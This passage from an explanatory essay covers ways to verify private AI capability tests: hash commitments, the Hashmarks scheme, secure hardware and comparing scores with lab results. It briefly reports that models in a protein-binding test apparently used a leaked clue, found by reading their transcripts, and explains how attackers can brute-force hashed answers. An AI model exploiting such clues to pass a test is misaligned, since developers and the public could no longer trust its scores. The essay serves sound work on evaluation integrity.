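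A developer could also release only part of a test, but it shouldn't choose which part. Suppose 16 of the 156 questions in TroubleshootingBench were faulty. If an outsider picked 20 questions at random, there would be about a 90% chance of including at least one faulty question. If OpenAI picked the 20, it could leave out every question it had doubts about.

Readers would also need to know that the published questions were the ones the model had answered, with no undisclosed corrections by the developer.

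### Hash commitments

A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody has a practical way to find a second text with the same hash. A developer can therefore publish a test's hash now and the test itself years later, and anyone can check that the two match.

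Suppose a test has one multiple-choice question. The correct answer is C, but the author mistakenly wrote B in the answer key.

1. In March, the developer puts the letter B through SHA-256, a standard hash function, and publishes the result, which begins df7e70e5.
2. In June, the developer tests a model and reports its score.
3. In December, the developer retires the question and publishes it along with the key.
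4. A reader puts the letter B through SHA-256 and gets the same string.

The reader now knows that the key was B in March. If the developer had changed it to A after seeing the model's answer, the hash would begin 559aead0 and wouldn't match. But the correct answer is C, so the key is wrong even though the hash matches.

Another problem with the example is that anyone can hash A, B, C and D in March and see which one gives df7e70e5, without waiting until December. The usual solution is to add a long random number to the text before hashing it and keep the number secret until the end.

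A real commitment would cover the questions, the scoring rules and the code as well as the key. If OpenAI had made one for the protein-binding test, the commitment would have preserved the name of the environment variable. The developer could also hash each question separately with its own random number. An outsider could then pick 20 questions at random for the developer to reveal, and the rest would stay secret.

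Commitments help show that the developer scored the model on the test it had prepared, but they don't prove that the developer reported the model's answers honestly. A developer could also commit to ten tests and reveal only the one with the best result. Readers could guard against this by asking about every commitment the developer has published.

### Hashmarks: public questions, hidden answers

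*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes a way to let anyone use a dangerous test without learning the answers. The questions are public, but each answer is published only as a hash. To check a model's answer, a tester hashes it and sees whether the result matches the published one.

The procedure also includes a check on the key:

1. Each expert writes questions and answers, hashes the answers and sends the questions and hashes to an auditor.
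2. The auditor sends each expert the questions that the others wrote.
3. The experts answer the ones they feel confident about, and hash those answers too.
4. The auditor keeps only the questions that enough experts answered and on which their hashes agree.

The auditor therefore doesn't need to see any answers to check that the experts agree. Their agreement is some evidence that the answer key is right, although the experts could share a mistake. Outsiders can also read the questions and calculate a score for any model they can use, so they don't have to trust the developer's calculation.

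The main weakness is that people can guess short answers. If the answer is yes or no, an attacker hashes both words and sees which one matches. Bricman recommends a hash function that is slow on purpose. With one of his suggested settings, an ordinary processor core takes about a minute per guess. At that speed, one core would need:

- two minutes for a yes-or-no question
- four minutes for a question with four options
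- about a week for a list of 10,000 chemicals

An attacker with 100 cores could try all 10,000 chemicals in under two hours. A language model can reduce the computation needed by putting the most likely answers first. If the right chemical is among its top 100 suggestions, one core will find it in less than two hours. Bricman accepts this and aims only to make guessing take enough computation that attackers look elsewhere. He also includes the question in the text that gets hashed, so that attackers can't reuse one table of hashes for every question.

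Answers also have to match exactly, because "ethanol" and "ethyl alcohol" produce different hashes even though they mean the same thing. Questions therefore need obscure answers with only one standard wording, such as the name of a chemical that has no common synonyms.

Hashmarks can't test most of the knowledge these tests are meant to measure, because each answer must match exactly and be hard to guess. An expert can often state the cause of a failed experiment, but two experts will rarely use the same words, so TroubleshootingBench's short written answers wouldn't work as a hashmark. A few kinds of relational knowledge would work, such as which of many reagents a laboratory uses. A preference between two research proposals wouldn't, because anyone could try both possible answers.

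### Private tests on private models

An outside tester may not want to show a developer its secret questions, because the developer could train on them, and the developer may not want to hand over its model's weights. *TRUCE* (2024) describes two ways to run the test anyway. One is to give the questions and the weights to a third party that both sides trust. The other is to use a trusted execution environment, a secure area of a computer whose contents are protected even from the people who run the machine. Each side encrypts its material so that only the secure area can decrypt it, and the secure area outputs the results.

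*Attestable Audits* (2025) adds a way for the public to check how a test was run. The system posts the results in a public registry, along with a cryptographic proof of what it ran. Users could then check that the model they are talking to is the one that passed the test.

*Double Blind Evals* (2026), a more recent proposal specifically for private benchmarks, argues that a contract or a promise to keep no logs may not prevent an accidental leak into later training. In its procedure, the tester first writes the questions and code using a mock interface in place of the real model. The questions and the model's weights then travel through encrypted connections into the secure area, where they are brought together for the first time. The technique already works on smaller problems. MLCommons, an AI benchmarking organisation, has used it to evaluate encrypted medical-imaging models on Google's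 cloud.

Protected mode slows AI models by a noticeable but manageable amount. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) ran two language models in this mode on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Users waited longer for answers, and the chip processed consistently less text. The slowdown varied by model, so an operator can't assume a fixed percentage. Both models were tiny compared with Astra or Fable 5.2, which need many chips. Nvidia's protection now also covers the links between chips, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

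That study argues that most operators would give up confidentiality if keeping it halved the work their chips could do. A company serving millions of customers might well make that choice, but a tester has far less reason to. At half the speed, a test of a few hundred questions that normally took three hours would take six. The computing cost is probably a smaller obstacle than persuading a developer to load its most valuable model into a system that outsiders helped to design.

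If the chip makers' protection works, secure hardware is the best option for keeping a test out of later training data and for proving that the score came from the stated model and code. It can't rule out that the developer had already trained on the same material from another source. It also can't show that the experts were qualified, the questions were sound or the answer key was accurate.

Running a test in a secure area could make a bad question harder to find. OpenAI found the clue in its protein-binding test by reading what the models had written while working, which nobody can do if only the final score leaves the secure area. The tester could ask for full transcripts, but developers guard their models' raw reasoning closely, and Transluce had to negotiate for access to it. As a compromise, the developer could check a random sample of transcripts for secrets and then release it to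 the tester.

### Comparing scores with results in the world

Employers have long checked tests without reading the questions, by seeing whether people with high scores do better at work. Wagner and Sternberg did this by comparing bank managers' scores with their pay rises. Outsiders could check a developer's private test of AI models the same way. They would compare the developer's published scores for several models with their own measurements of how well each model did the work the test is supposed to represent.

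Scores on OpenAI's troubleshooting tests would naturally be compared with how many novices succeed in the lab with each model. Active Site's trial measured this for the models of 2025. For tests about making weapons, nobody can safely measure the real outcome, so even if the scores matched lab results well, those results would come from a harmless substitute task.

Comparing test scores with laboratory results reveals little unless many models are tested. With only eight, the correlation has to be at least 0.71 to be statistically significant. Even a high correlation could be misleading. Stronger models do better at nearly everything, so a vocabulary test might also predict success in the laboratory.

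A partial correlation shows how closely two measures are related after allowing for a third, such as a general benchmark. Suppose the private test has a correlation of 0.80 with laboratory results, and the general benchmark has a correlation of 0.85 with each of them. The partial correlation is:

(0.80 − 0.85 × 0.85) ÷ (1 − 0.85²) = 0.28

The private test adds much less than it seemed to, because the public benchmark already predicted most of what the private test predicted. Gottfredson made much the same objection to tests of practical intelligence.

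LabWorkBench would be easier to check because it tests predictions. A laboratory could record predictions from GPT-Rosalind and GPT-5.5 before each protocol change it already planned to make, then count how often each model was right. Confirming GPT-Rosalind's reported lead would take about 350 changes, so several laboratories would have to pool their records. If the lead didn't appear, they would have good reason to doubt the LabWorkBench result, but they wouldn't know whether the problem was the questions, the answer key or the training data.
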